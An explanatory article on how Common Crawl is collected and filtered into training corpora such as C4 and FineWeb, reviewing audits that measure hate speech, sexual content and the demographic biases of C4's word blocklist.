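# Undesirable content and bias in Common Crawl: the Luccioni–Viviano and Dodge et al. audits

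## How Common Crawl becomes training data

Common Crawl is a Californian non-profit that downloads a few billion web pages at a time and publishes them as a free archive. Much of the text used to train today's language models comes from it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and only a handful of companies run crawlers that can collect that much text.

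In 2021, two research teams examined what Common Crawl contributes to the models trained on it. Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano counted hate speech and sexual content in a sample of the crawl itself. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues studied the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), an English dataset that Google researchers had made by filtering one Common Crawl snapshot. Understanding either audit requires knowing how pages enter the archive and how they are processed before a model is trained on them.

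### The archive and its selection rule

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after several years at Google. According to Stefan Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Elbaz left Google because he feared that its store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted small companies and individuals to have the same data. He has chaired Common Crawl ever since, and for most of its history he was its only funder. For the study, Baack interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer in mid-2023, when the organisation had three employees.

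The crawler works from a database of known addresses, 25 billion of them in August 2023. Since 2017 it has chosen among them mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a domain by following links from other domains. For a domain $x$ the usual definition is

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links leading from domain $y$ to domain $x$. A domain that links to $x$ directly adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to $x$ adds nothing. Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages. Harmonic centrality treats all linking domains alike, and the engineer told Baack that it keeps out spam better. Every page inherits the score of its domain. The crawler then adds points for addresses it has never fetched, or has not fetched for some time, and moves the cutoff up or down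 until the month's list is full. A high score therefore helps a domain twice, since it makes inclusion likelier and also brings in more of the domain's pages.

Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest snapshot holds 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, fetched between 6 and 19 November and totalling 382 tebibytes (about 420 terabytes) uncompressed. Some 768 million of the addresses, or 35%, were new to the archive. The organisation's home page, Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, puts the whole collection at over 300 billion pages. Its figure of 3 to 5 billion new pages a month is out of date, since the snapshots announced on Common Crawl's blog from January to August 2026 held between 1.97 and 2.3 billion pages each, many of them repeat visits.

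### Why the hate speech stays in

This selection rule does not depend on what a page contains, and Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in. The director told Baack that a researcher might want to measure how common hate speech is in some country and would need that material, so "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". This approach reflects Elbaz's original idea of a public resource with as many uses as possible, most of which nobody can foresee.

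Spam is the one exception. In 2011 Common Crawl argued that it should keep spam too, since people who build spam filters need examples of it. It has since changed its position, mostly for practical reasons. Networks of junk pages that link to one another can trap the crawler until they fill most of a snapshot, and staff now intervene by hand to free the crawler.

Baack's complaint that Common Crawl does not annotate its data is now slightly out of date. In autumn 2025 Common Crawl added quality and topic labels from GneissWeb, an IBM project, to help users select pages. The labels do not remove any pages, and the example topics in the announcement are medicine, education and technology, so developers who want to exclude hate speech still have to find it themselves.

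### A sample, but of what?

Common Crawl is a sample of the web, though people often describe it as a copy of the internet. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls it "a copy of the Internet" in one answer and "a sample of the web" in another. The crawl engineer told Baack that the claim of completeness is "absolutely not true" and that the archive covers a very small part of the addresses that exist. Common Crawl puts its frontier, the pages it could go on to fetch, at over a trillion, so a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages is roughly 0.2% of that.

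Common Crawl's small sample of the web is skewed in several known ways. Ranking by links favours well-connected domains, and Baack argues that it makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear. Most of the text is English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. The crawler takes only some pages from each site. It also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and Facebook and the *New York Times* use this file to block it from most or all of their pages. The engineer, who said he understands the size of the web less every year, called the data "reasonably representative", by which he seems to have meant that it contains plenty of relevant material.

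The selection is fairly stable. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Common Crawl staff members Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) fitted a statistical model to the snapshots of 2020 to 2025. They estimated that about 40% of the domains within the crawler's reach form a persistent core that every snapshot captures, while the rest appear in some snapshots but not others. They also point out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. A count of hate speech in Common Crawl does not directly estimate how much there is on the web at large.

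### From pages to a corpus

Developers filter the archive before training on it because it contains too many menus, error messages and duplicates, as well as abuse and pornography. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* describes the usual filtering techniques. Pipelines differ in which techniques they use and in what order, but they generally follow a similar route.

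Text extraction comes first. Common Crawl publishes each snapshot as raw HTML and as plain text. In the November 2026 snapshot, the compressed text takes up 6 tebibytes, compared with 88 for the HTML. Developers can use this text or run their own extraction software on the HTML, which takes more resources but gives them more control over how much of the navigation menus and similar clutter is left in.

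Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that a document is in a given language, and the pipeline keeps the document if that probability passes a threshold. The most widely used versions of Common Crawl are English only.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Developers usually combine several snapshots, which contain many of the same pages because the crawler keeps returning to popular domains. A pipeline can compute a short fingerprint for each page or paragraph and delete any whose fingerprint matches an earlier one, though finding near-copies requires looser matching.

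The next step, quality filtering, keeps pages that resemble a reference source the developer has chosen as an example of good text, such as Wikipedia. EleutherAI, a research group that released an open corpus called The Pile, used pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times as its reference. It trained a classifier to recognise similar text, then set the similarity threshold to get a corpus of the size it needed. Baack objects that Reddit's users are a narrow group and that some belong to toxic communities, whose favourite links then also count as good text.

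Finally, content filtering is meant to remove offensive material, and the two common tools are blocklists and toxicity classifiers. A blocklist is a list of words, and the pipeline discards any document that contains one of them. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how hateful, abusive or obscene a text is, and the pipeline removes texts that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A blocklist takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context. A classifier can take some account of context, but its errors are much harder to trace.

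### Perplexity and the CCNet ranking

Some pipelines filter for quality with a language model in place of a classifier. The measure they use is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words $w_1,\dots,w_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a text has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Had the probabilities been 1/10, 1/50, 1/20 and 1/100, the perplexity would have been about 32.

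CCNet, a pipeline that Guillaume Wenzek and colleagues at Facebook published in 2019, ranks Common Crawl pages by how closely their text resembles Wikipedia. It removes duplicate paragraphs, sorts the pages by language, and scores each page with a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia in that language. The model predicts each word or piece of a word from the four before it. The score, called perplexity, is lower when the model predicts the text better. CCNet then divides the pages in each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. The head has the lowest perplexity and so reads most like Wikipedia. A developer can keep only the head, or the head and the middle.

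Perplexity measures only how closely a page resembles the text the language model was trained on. A racist essay in encyclopaedic prose can land in the head, while a friendly forum thread full of slang and missing punctuation may well end up in the tail. A quality filter based on perplexity therefore can't be relied on to remove hateful pages unless they are also badly written.

### What C4 keeps

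C4 uses neither perplexity nor any trained quality or toxicity classifier. Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built it from the April 2019 snapshot to train a model called T5, and they relied on simple rules. In the summary that Dodge and colleagues give, the pipeline works as follows:

1. It deletes every line that does not end in a terminal punctuation mark, and every line of fewer than three words.
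2. It discards documents with fewer than five sentences.
3. It discards documents that contain "Lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers use as placeholder text.
4. It discards documents that contain any word on a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".
5. It discards documents unless a language detector gives a probability of at least 0.99 that they are in English.

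Raffel and colleagues had a few other rules, including one against repeated passages. Most of the rules are meant to remove menus and fragments. Only the blocklist addresses offensive content.

Google had released the scripts to create C4 but not the corpus itself, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues therefore released a downloadable copy, along with two less filtered versions. In these datasets, a document is the text from a single web address, and a token is roughly a word or punctuation mark.

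| Version | Filters applied | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.EN.NOCLEAN | English detection only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST | All except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4.EN | All | 365 million | 156 billion |

The housekeeping rules remove nearly two thirds of the English documents and about 86% of the tokens. The blocklist then removes another 30 million documents, which make up under 8% of the remaining documents but contain 42 billion tokens, or 21% of the remaining tokens. The documents it removes average about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it keeps, presumably because one listed word is enough to remove a document and longer documents have more chances to contain one.

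### Who trained on it

Google used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, which were among the largest English language models of their day. The training data for Meta's first Llama model included C4 and a separate portion of Common Crawl processed with the CCNet pipeline. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used some filtered version of Common Crawl. The number may be higher, because some developers disclosed too little to tell. He reports that more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT descended, came from Common Crawl. However, OpenAI sampled its smaller sources more heavily, and Common Crawl's share of the training mix was 60% according to its paper.

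Paris and colleagues list RefinedWeb, RedPajama, Dolma, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC among the corpora that developers have drawn from Common Crawl since C4. Dolma comes from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of C4's auditors worked, and FineWeb from the company Hugging Face. Their developers all start from much the same pages and compete on how they filter them.

In 2021, Luccioni and Viviano examined what the raw crawl contained, while Dodge and colleagues examined both what C4 contained and what Google's filters had removed from it. Dodge and colleagues found the removed text in the less filtered versions of C4.

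## What the crawl and C4 contain

### Three detectors, one sample

In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano examined the Common Crawl snapshot of November and December 2020, which held 2.6 billion pages. Common Crawl splits each snapshot into files of tens of thousands of pages. Luccioni and Viviano had limited hardware, so they drew 1% of the files at random and ended up with 5,835,339 pages, about 81 GB of text. One per cent of the snapshot would be about 26 million pages, so they must have dropped most of what they drew, presumably when filtering by language. The study's code, *Tools associated with What's in the Box?* (2021), reads Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, so any menus and sidebars left in that text counted as part of the page.

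Luccioni and Viviano ran three hate-speech detectors over the sample. DELIMIT is a neural classifier built on Google's language model BERT and trained on social media posts, and it takes some account of context. HateSonar is a much simpler model, a logistic regression trained on posts from Twitter and web forums. It gives each word or phrase a weight, adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability. The third detector needs no training. It searches for n-grams (short sequences of consecutive words) from a list taken from Hatebase, an online database of slurs. Because this kind of matching raises many false alarms, Luccioni and Viviano flagged a page only if it contained at least three n-grams from the list.

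DELIMIT flagged 5.24% of the pages, HateSonar 4.02% and the n-gram list 6.38%. The detectors picked up different kinds of content, so their similar totals don't confirm one another. When Luccioni and Viviano read some of the flagged pages, they found that the n-gram list had caught racial slurs, HateSonar had caught debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories, and many of DELIMIT's pages were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Depending on how far the three sets overlap, at least one detector could have flagged anywhere from 6.4% to 15.6% of the pages.

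Luccioni and Viviano did not measure how many of the flagged pages were really hateful. The flags may be unreliable, because DELIMIT and HateSonar were trained on short posts and the pages in the sample average more than 2,000 words.

Luccioni and Viviano searched for sexual content using only a list of n-grams they compiled from adult websites, because they found no ready-made text classifier to compare it with. At least one of these n-grams appeared on 2.36% of pages.

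### The threshold decides the count

The 6.38% figure depends heavily on the threshold of three hate n-grams per page. A threshold of one would raise it to 17.78%, or just over a million pages, and a threshold of ten would lower it to 1.16%, or about 68,000 pages.

The count of sexual pages depends much less on how many matches are required than the count of hate pages does. Of the pages with at least one sexual n-gram, 31% have ten or more, compared with under 7% for hate n-grams. Pornographic pages tend to contain many pornographic words, whereas a term from the hate list usually appears alone or nearly so, as one would expect if many of the matches are quotations or ordinary words that double as slurs. The sexual count is therefore probably the more trustworthy of the two.

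Luccioni and Viviano also tested whether perplexity filtering removes this material. They split the sample into thirds by perplexity, as CCNet does, and published figures for the best-scoring and worst-scoring thirds. Because the thirds are equal in size, subtraction gives approximate figures for the middle one.

| Pages flagged | Whole sample | Best third | Middle third (calculated) | Worst third |
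|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+ sexual n-grams | 2.36% | 1.81% | 1.3% | 3.97% |
| 3+ sexual n-grams | 1.36% | 0.42% | 0.6% | 3.11% |
| 10+ sexual n-grams | 0.73% | 0.08% | 0.1% | 1.98% |
| 1+ hate n-grams | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.2% | 17.19% |
| 3+ hate n-grams | 6.38% | 6.19% | 4.7% | 8.26% |
| 10+ hate n-grams | 1.16% | 1.17% | 0.6% | 1.70% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 3.5% | 5.09% |
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 4.3% | 5.66% |

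Perplexity filtering works fairly well on pornography but does very little about hate speech. In the third of pages with the best perplexity scores, the share with three or more sexual n-grams falls from 1.36% to 0.42%, and pages with ten or more nearly disappear. The share with three or more hate n-grams falls only from 6.38% to 6.19%, and the share that DELIMIT flags rises.

By the n-gram count and by DELIMIT, the middle third contains less hate than the top or bottom third. A developer who tightened the filter from the top two thirds to the top third would therefore get a slightly more hateful corpus by these measures. The most likely explanation is that pages resembling Wikipedia include a lot of history, politics and news, and that the detectors count some of this writing as hate speech because it quotes slurs and discusses the people who use them.

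### A language model as the judge

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) draws that distinction. The team, all at Microsoft, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They wrote a long prompt telling the model to put each page into one of three classes for each of five kinds of harm. A page is toxic if it promotes the harm, topical if it discusses the harm neutrally, and otherwise safe. For example, a forum post that praises terrorism is toxic, and an encyclopaedia article on the history of riots is topical.

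| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Topical: sexual | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Topical: hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The two studies' estimates of sexual content are roughly similar. Mendu and colleagues' figure is 2.2%, and Luccioni and Viviano found at least one sexual n-gram on 2.36% of pages. The gap is wider if only pages with three or more sexual n-grams are counted, which lowers Luccioni and Viviano's figure to 1.36%.

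The estimates for hate differ by a factor of at least twenty. The 2021 detectors flagged between 4% and 6.4% of pages, while GPT-4o classified 0.2% as toxic, even though the toxic category is broader and also includes violence.

Mendu and colleagues tested their GPT-4o prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. For hate and violence, 73% of the pages it called toxic were toxic (a precision of 0.73), and it found 61% of the toxic pages (a recall of 0.61). If recall was the same on the full million pages, the true share of such pages is at most about 0.33%. Missed pages would account for the whole gap only if the prompt had missed 19 of every 20 hateful pages.

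The precision figure is harder to apply to the crawl because the team chose the test pages so that every harm was well represented. Of the 491 test pages, 43 promoted hate or violence, a far higher proportion than in the crawl. But any false positives by GPT-4o would mean that the true share is even lower and the gap even wider.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the definition and from false alarms in 2021. The definition explains much of it, since adding the topical pages raises the newer figure to 1.4% and leaves the older ones only three to five times higher. The rest could be pages with a stray slur in the comments, pornography with racist wording that GPT-4o counted only as sexual, or mistakes by classifiers trained on tweets. The 2021 percentages are best read as the share of pages with hateful or hateful-looking language. Pages written to promote hatred are much rarer,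 probably well under 1% of the crawl.

That is still a lot of text. At 0.2%, a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages would contain over four million such pages.

### What filtering changes

C4 and FineWeb both have a slightly larger share of toxic hate than the raw crawl, and a far larger share of topical material. Mendu and colleagues attribute the increase in topical material to the loss of shopping pages, which are common in Common Crawl but tend to be removed by the quality rules of C4 and FineWeb. Removing them raises the share of news, health, law and other text written in full sentences.

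The share of sexual content does drop. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity of both corpora to keyword filters, citing C4's blocklist. This appears to be a mistake for FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes removing adult content by blocking the web addresses of known pornographic sites, regardless of the words on the page. The FineWeb team borrowed several of C4's rules, such as those against very short documents, placeholder text and curly brackets, after training small models to see which ones helped. They did not adopt the word blocklist, even though Colin Raffel, who led the work on C4, is a co-author of the paper. The FineWeb team warns in its documentation that "a significant number of documents" in the dataset could still count as toxic.

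Mendu and colleagues' numbers fit this reading. FineWeb has nearly three times C4's share of topical sexual pages, the class that includes sexual health advice. A word blocklist would remove many of these pages. FineWeb also has a larger share of toxic sexual pages, 0.9% against 0.5%. The comparison is rough because C4 comes from a single snapshot and FineWeb from 96 snapshots over a decade, and their other filters differ.

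Self-inflicted harm accounts for 1.6 percentage points of FineWeb's 3.9% total, more than any other category. In all three corpora, this category consists mostly of extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts, and it is also where the prompt's precision was lowest on the test pages, at 0.59. The totals therefore don't show that FineWeb is about as toxic as the unfiltered crawl.

### Searching the whole corpus

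In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) object to sampling altogether, arguing that small samples can miss rare clusters of toxic pages and patterns specific to one site or language. They propose indexing the complete training set instead, much as a search engine does, by recording which documents contain each word and where it occurs in them. They built such an index for 1.5 terabytes of web text in four languages, and most searches took milliseconds. Dodge and colleagues had put a similar index of C4 online in 2021.

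The objection holds for rare material but matters little for the percentages above. With 5.8 million pages, the random error on a share of 5% is around a hundredth of a percentage point, or somewhat more because the pages were sampled in whole files. The doubts about those percentages concern what the detectors count, so a complete index doesn't resolve them.

The same group's next index, described in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), covers 8.6 trillion tokens of the training data for Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Building it took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model. The group searched it for the words on C4's blocklist and found at least one in 662 million English documents. Their indexing speeds imply a total of about 5.3 billion English web documents, so roughly one in eight contained a blocklisted word.

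Most of this English text is FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value. The Apertus team had already filtered it for toxicity too, so it would be surprising if an eighth of it were obscene. The three most common matches were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually".

The search found blocklist words in 203 million French documents, compared with 15 million German ones. One of the three most common French matches was *péter*, a vulgar word for breaking wind. The software strips accents and ignores capitals, so it presumably also matched the name Peter.

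An index does help with terms so rare that a 1% sample might contain a handful of examples or none. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for the names of chemicals used in weapons. Common substances with many innocent uses dominated the counts, but for two rare compounds closely tied to weapons synthesis, a substantial number of the matches were in languages other than English, which an audit of English pages would miss.

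### Where C4's text comes from

Dodge and colleagues also examined which websites C4's text came from. The largest source is patents.google.com. Wikipedia and news sites such as the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera also rank high, along with open-access scientific journals, the document-sharing site Scribd and the stock-tipping site Fool.com. Few of C4's 25 largest sources were among the 25 most visited websites at the time.

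C4 also includes about 34 million tokens from 58,394 pages on American military websites and 1.2 million from those of the British armed forces and Ministry of Defence. The military pages surprised people, though they make up about 0.02% of the corpus. C4 is also contaminated with some of the test questions and answers that researchers use to evaluate models. The share of test items with exact matches in C4 ranges from under 2% to over 50%, depending on the test.

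Web pages rarely show reliably when they were written, so Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, had first saved each of a million addresses. By this measure, 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019, with a long tail of older ones. The Archive had saved only about 65% of the addresses, and it sometimes first saves a page many months after publication, so some of the text is older than it appears.

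Dodge et al. located the servers of 175,000 randomly chosen pages from C4 and found 51.3% in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a loose guide to where the writers are, and these figures surely overstate the imbalance. Many websites rent space in data centres abroad, so a Nigerian newspaper on an American server counts as American. Some providers also keep copies of a site in several countries and serve whichever is nearest.

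In April 2023 The Washington Post, working with the Allen Institute for AI, analyzed the websites in C4 and counted 15 million, averaging about 24 pages each. Gizmodo reported that the two largest, Google Patents and Wikipedia, supplied only 0.46% and 0.19% of all tokens, so removing any one site hardly changes the corpus.

The *Post* also found right-wing and white supremacist sites that had passed through Google's filters. An essay on racial supremacy breaks none of C4's rules if it avoids the listed words and ends its sentences with full stops. According to a summary of the *Post*'s article, *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart*, C4 also included at least 27 sites that the US government had identified as markets for pirated and counterfeit goods.

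### Text that no person wrote

The patents also matter because machines produced some of their English text. Patent offices generally require applications in a particular language, such as Japanese in Japan, and Google translates foreign patents into English by machine. Many older patents were originally on paper, and Google converts the scanned pages to text with software that makes characteristic errors, such as misspelling or skipping words. Some old foreign patents went through both processes, so the translation software worked from text that already contained scanning errors.

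Dodge and colleagues counted 90,671 patents in C4, of which 70,489 came from the US patent office. The eight listed offices that require a language other than English, led by Japan, China and South Korea, account for 9,588, or a little over 10%. This is an upper bound on machine translations from those offices, since many of them also let applicants submit their own translations. Another 7,448 patents come from the European Patent Office, the World Intellectual Property Organization and a group of smaller offices, and their originals may or may not have been in English. Even if all of these were translations too, the total would be about 17,000 of C4's 365 million documents, or 0.005%.

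Patents average nearly 8,000 tokens each, based on combining this count with the *Post*'s percentage, so their share of the text is larger than their share of the documents, though still very small. Dodge and colleagues write of "significant amounts of machine-generated text", but they measured only the contribution of one patent website, which they chose because it is C4's largest source. A patent's issuing office is also a strong clue to its original language. Ordinary web pages have no such clue, and C4 may well contain many more translated pages that nobody has counted.

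C4's pages also predate ChatGPT by more than three years. Dodge and colleagues expected the machine-written share of web text to grow, and FineWeb includes snapshots up to 2024, by which time anyone could publish such text cheaply. Measuring that share requires a classifier that recognises AI writing, and its false positives would matter just as they do for hate speech. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of human-written pages would produce an estimate of about 4% AI text for a crawl that had none.

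## What C4's word blocklist removed

Google's engineers took C4's blocklist from Shutterstock, a stock photography company that made the list to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. According to the notes published with the list, Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), staff choose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admits that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures.

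A needless entry on the blocklist does almost no harm when a photo site uses the list to filter search suggestions. If the site never suggests the word "sex", customers can still type it themselves. In C4, the same entry removes every page that contains the word.

### The engineers' account

Orr, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, recounts a July 2022 interview with one of C4's makers. Nine engineers were developing T5, and none of them was "the dataset person". They had little time to curate text by hand. They wanted others to be able to reproduce the data, so Google's lawyers restricted them to public sources, which ruled out Google's own web crawl.

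The engineers were also reluctant to decide for themselves what counts as harmful. Using a public list left that responsibility with the people who wrote it, and Google would not have let the team release a list of its own. The interviewee called the list "the best bad option". The engineers may have left "sex" in Shutterstock's version because an edited list might have counted as theirs.

The interviewee also told Orr that the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection, given a year after Dodge and colleagues published their audit, so hindsight may have made the loss seem more expected than it was.

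The blocklist affected T5's vocabulary as well as its training data. Google built the vocabulary, the set of word pieces the model uses, from text that the list had already filtered. As a result, T5 has no piece for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Long pages are at greater risk

Dodge and colleagues could isolate the list's effect because two of their versions of C4 differ only in the blocklist. Any document in the version without it but not in the final C4 must have contained a listed word. These 30 million documents are 7.6% of the total but hold 21% of the tokens, so the list disproportionately removed long pages.

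A simple model shows how much length can matter. Suppose that one word in 6,000 is on the list and that listed words turn up at random. The chance that the filter removes a page of $n$ words is then

$$P(\text{removed})=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{6000}\right)^{n}$$

which is 8% for a page of 500 words and 57% for a page of 5,000. Real listed words cluster on pornographic pages, so the true increase is less steep. Still, a long court judgment or a novel is much more exposed than a product description.

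### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist had removed. They used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that were frequent in a document and rare in the others. Only 16 of the groups were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the documents. The other groups covered subjects such as medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

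If the sample is representative, about 9 million of the 30 million removed documents belong to largely sexual groups. Not all of the other 21 million were removed by mistake, since some groups consisted of hate speech. Sorting by vocabulary is also crude, so an advice page on contraception could easily land in a sexual group. But a filter meant for obscene and hateful text clearly removed a lot of ordinary writing too.

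### Pages that mention gay and lesbian people

Next, Dodge and colleagues tested whether the list tends to remove pages that mention particular groups. They wrote 22 search patterns for terms of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each term and removal. PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated. For a mention $m$ and removal $r$,

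$$\mathrm{PMI}(m,r)=\log_2\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}=\log_2\frac{p(r\mid m)}{p(r)}$$

where $p(r)$ is the overall chance of removal, 0.076, and $p(r\mid m)$ is the chance of removal for pages that contain the term. If the filter removes pages with some term at the ordinary rate of 7.6%, the PMI is 0. If it removes 30.4% of them, four times the ordinary rate, the PMI is 2. (A different base for the logarithm changes the scale but not the ranking.)

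The terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest PMI, above the racial and ethnic terms. Part of that gap may come from the search patterns. The patterns for race match "black" and "white", which are usually just colours, whereas "lesbian" has no other everyday meaning. Pages about black shoes or white paint therefore pull the scores for race towards zero.

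A high PMI also doesn't show whether the removals were wrong, because "lesbian" and "gay" are common words on pornographic sites. Dodge and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning the two words. They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating. These shares are uncertain because the samples are small. Assuming 50 documents for each word, the 95% ranges are roughly 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

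### African American English

The audit's best-known finding concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues classified each page by its wording rather than trying to guess who wrote it, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. They used a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations. The model used US census data on race and ethnicity to learn which words are associated with which local populations. It gives each page a probability for each of four varieties of English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the page to the most likely one.

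| Variety | Removed by the blocklist | Share of the final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% (calculated) |

One cause is that the list includes a spelling of the n-word that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues point out that people find it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but the blocklist applies no matter who uses the word.

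Weighted by group size, the removal rates for each dialect imply that the list removed about 6.3% of all documents, but it actually removed 7.6%. Some documents may be missing from the dialect count. This discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the 42% and 6.2% removal rates.

The 42% loss came from text that was already scarce. If the 0.07% of C4 in African American English is what remained after that loss, the dialect would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the blocklist. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Data Caricatures* by running the same classifier over both versions of C4. They found 447,032 such documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Their share fell from about one page in 880 to one in 1,300.

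More seriously, the classifier was trained on tweets and may not work well on web pages. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English with backgrounds in linguistics to check about a thousand texts it had picked out. The classifier did worst when it was most confident. The annotators found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23.0% of the texts it gave a probability of 0.9 or higher, compared with 44.7% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and of performers such as Lil Wayne.

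The 42% is therefore best read as the removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from Black neighbourhoods. Most of those pages may not contain African American English. Pages full of rap titles and lyrics are also quite likely to contain a swear word, so the removal rate for everyday African American English could well be lower than 42%.

It probably isn't as low as the rate for White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues also looked for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found all of them less often in the filtered version of C4. They searched only pages that the tweet classifier had scored fairly high, so this check isn't fully independent of that classifier. But because it relies on grammar, a list of rappers' names would have little effect on it.

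The blocklist did some of what Google wanted. Annotators judged fewer texts inappropriate for a model to produce, and fewer to reinforce stereotypes, in the filtered version than in the unfiltered one. Even after filtering, they judged 28.9% inappropriate and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. The list missed some of these texts because of spellings such as "fuk". These percentages are unreliable because the annotators hardly agreed with one another. Their kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.19 for inappropriateness and slightly below zero for stereotypes.

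### Women and transgender people

Two later studies applied the same list to newer web pages. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They identified the people named in the pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. For each of seven filters, they counted how many mentions of each group were in text the filter would remove. They used the label "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for some minorities in Western countries, including African Americans.

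| Mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
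| Quality filter based on links from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men. Pornography accounts for part of this gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. The list matched "dick" more often than any other word, so it presumably also removed some mentions of men named Dick.

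The blocklist has little effect on the overall gender balance, lowering women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The imbalance already in the crawl is much larger than this change, with nearly four mentions of men for every mention of a woman. However, Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list sentence by sentence, whereas C4 discards the whole page. C4's losses would therefore be larger for every group, and the gap between men and women might be different.

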